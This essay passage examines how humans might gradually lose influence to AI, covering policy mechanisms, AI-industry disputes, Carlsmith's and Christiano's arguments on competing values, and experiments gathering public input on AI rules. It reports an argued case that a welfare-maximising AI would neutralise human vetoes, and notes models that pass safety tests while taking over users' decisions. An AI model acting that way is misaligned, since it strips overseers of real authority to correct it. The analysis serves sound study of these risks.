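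*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that gradual accounts are too vague because they bring in the economy, politics and culture without working out in enough detail how each would change. The oil comparison shows why detail matters. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one, so a state's income does not determine how it treats its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, police and govern, whereas a fully automated state would not. No such state has existed, so the argument is hard to confirm or dismiss.

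Norway's experience suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a formal model of AI with its own interests. In the model, cooperation ends once the AI neither needs people nor cares about them. Laws could still protect people if those laws stayed binding after people lost their leverage, but the paper does not explain what would keep them binding.

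Even ending competition altogether might not preserve human values. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no rivals, whose only goal is human welfare, would have a reason to make human vetoes ineffective, because it would count each mistaken veto as a loss of welfare. People would keep their formal authority, but using it would no longer change anything.

### What the proposed mechanisms would change

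Most of the mechanisms that governments and companies are discussing are designed for sudden dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and escaped models. Their effect on a slow loss of human influence is mostly indirect.

| Mechanism | Effect on a slow loss of influence |
|---|---|
| Slower training and waiting periods | People get more time to adapt, but existing models go on replacing workers |
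| Limits on the number of chips | Fewer AI workers can run at once, so replacement is slower |
| Safety tests and embedded evaluators | Little, because a model can pass every test and still take over its users' decisions |
| Inspection of data centres | Inspectors can confirm which model is running, but not whether an official really weighed its advice |
| AI negotiators and arbitrators | Could speed up the loss if officials approve terms they don't understand |
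| Required human decisions and taxes on AI income | Address the problem directly, at a cost to any country that acts alone |

Even MIRI's strict draft treaty lets companies keep running their existing models. Kulveit and colleagues propose the measures in the last row, along with limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could become weaker than countries whose people had already lost control.

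Tax policy shows that governments can cooperate on this kind of problem, and how such cooperation weakens. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, so that companies could not play them off against each other. In 2025 the United States persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American multinationals from important parts of the scheme. A shared tax on AI profits would face the same difficulty, because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

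Armed forces may be an easier place to start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country should insist on human control of its adversaries' weapons. A government can distrust a rival's officers and still prefer them to an autonomous system that no one can talk out of an attack. The obstacle is verification, because an officer who approves every target within two seconds looks much the same in the records as one who considers each target.

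### The argument inside the AI companies

This question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

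Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

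His distinction works for any single decision, but the slow process depends on how many tasks are handed over in total. If AI systems draft the laws, brief the ministers and predict the protests, people may have handed over most of government without ever deciding to. To notice this in time, someone would have to keep track of how much AI is doing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation.

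Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks much of the industry expects machines to replace people as the main force in society. He calls this a "silent consensus" and wants people to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry hold this view because they consider the outcome inevitable, whether or not they like it. If it seems inevitable because of competition, an agreement could prove them wrong.

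Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin reports that they would set the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman added that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such a limit would help people understand and correct the systems they rely on. It would do little for their bargaining power, because an AI accountant no better than a human one will still replace her if it costs a tenth as much. The developers would also have to say whose capabilities count, because if the measure is a person working with an AI assistant, the limit would rise whenever the assistant improved.

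### Can good values compete?

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes work from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect the children does none of the guarding, but the guard's work still serves the parent's values. Similarly, AI could do nearly all the world's work in service of human values. Carlsmith thinks human labour will eventually be uncompetitive almost everywhere, and asks whether good values would then survive competition with other values.

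Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives one reason to think human values would be preserved. Suppose people with good values own 90% of the world's resources and a ruthless group owns the rest. The people with good values can copy any plan the ruthless group uses to gain power, and later spend their gains on things they care about. They should therefore still own about 90% at the end. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

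The argument fails when good values make some strategies impossible to copy. Carlsmith gives several examples. Good actors may refuse to lie or cause suffering, and they have to keep fragile human bodies alive. They may stop to consider whether a plan is right while a rival carries it out. Some bad values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. Small handicaps add up over time. If the ruthless group's resources grow just 1% a year faster, its share rises from 10% to half in about 220 years.

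Carlsmith's hardest case is a group he compares to locusts, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Coordination can help rivals who both want to use the galaxy for something, because both would gain by agreeing not to burn it. The locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn it. He thinks Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" blurs this difference. The only remedies against locusts are to prevent them from arising or to keep them weak.

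How much this matters depends partly on whether distant settlements can defend themselves using few resources. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that they can, and that everything is lost otherwise, they should expect doing nothing about locusts to lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith adds that a locust world might not be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent and might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require much control over competition, which he finds frightening. Nobody can check claims about galaxies, but scruples, caution and the need to protect human bodies could already be disadvantages in an AI race this decade.

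### Whose values, and for how long?

An agreement that stops competition from eroding values can also lock them in, even when the people in charge are sincere and don't want to become tyrants. A worldwide agreement on values in 1700, for example, would probably have permitted slavery.

Some economists think competition is also how people find out what is worth valuing. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", Friedrich Hayek argued that competition is useful because nobody can predict its results. If a planner already knew which goods people wanted and how to make them cheaply, rival firms would not be needed to find out. Hayek later applied similar reasoning to morals, arguing that groups follow different customs without fully understanding them, and that groups with more successful customs grow or attract imitators.

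Robin Hanson fears that this process is breaking down. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024), he argues that the world once had many separate cultures, and that war, famine and disease eliminated those with harmful customs. Elites everywhere now share much the same culture, customs change quickly, and few societies fail, so bad customs can spread unchecked. He cites falling birth rates as evidence, although people also have fewer children because they prefer to. A global agreement on values would make the world even more uniform.

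Hanson reaches different conclusions from Kulveit and colleagues, but they all think culture has stayed tolerable for people because unhealthy communities failed. But this process favours whatever helps its participants spread, so if most of them are AI systems, it will favour what works for AI systems.

The end of the slave trade does not fit the idea that competition produces good values either. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, then used its navy and treaties to suppress other countries' slave trading. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this cost about 1.8% of Britain's national income over sixty years. Britain could do this partly because no other navy could challenge its own. Open argument had turned people against the trade, and Britain's strong position let them act on their new views. A pause in an AI race could give people similar room to act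 on their values, provided that they remained free to argue.

Toby Ord proposes something similar on a larger scale in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, deciding what future it wanted. During this "long reflection", people would avoid irreversible steps, while ordinary life and experiments continued. Hanson objects that it would take something like a world government to hold back everyone who wanted to move on. Such a government might never agree that the reflection was over. The proposal is easier to defend if it delays only a few irreversible acts, such as giving an AI system powers that nobody can revoke, rather than progress in general.

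### Asking people what they want

Companies currently decide most of what AI systems treat as right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers whether this coerces users who reject the companies' rules, and argues that any coercion comes from the people who wrote the rules. Whether it is coercion also depends on background conditions. For example, someone who can easily switch to another AI has less reason to complain than someone whose government uses only one.

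Researchers have tested ways of asking the public instead. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with the rules Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's list did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's rules, and showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories. The list left out statements that divided participants, such as whether to put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the method did not settle the hardest disagreements.

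In a 2024 experiment, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman addressed such disagreements by asking 500 Americans how an AI should respond to divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot asked each participant what they would pay attention to when making such a choice, and participants then judged which of these considerations were wiser. Afterwards, 89% said the result was fair even if others had not ranked their own consideration as the wisest. That is encouraging, but it is much easier to approve of a procedure than to live under a rule one opposes.

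Both samples were American. In the PRISM project (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers from 21 language models in about 8,000 conversations. The models' rankings depended on who rated them, so a company that asks only its own country's public may get an answer that people elsewhere would reject.

Public input has had little binding force so far. Anthropic added one principle from its 2023 exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. All three projects asked people how a chatbot should behave, not how much of the economy or the government they were willing to hand over to AI.
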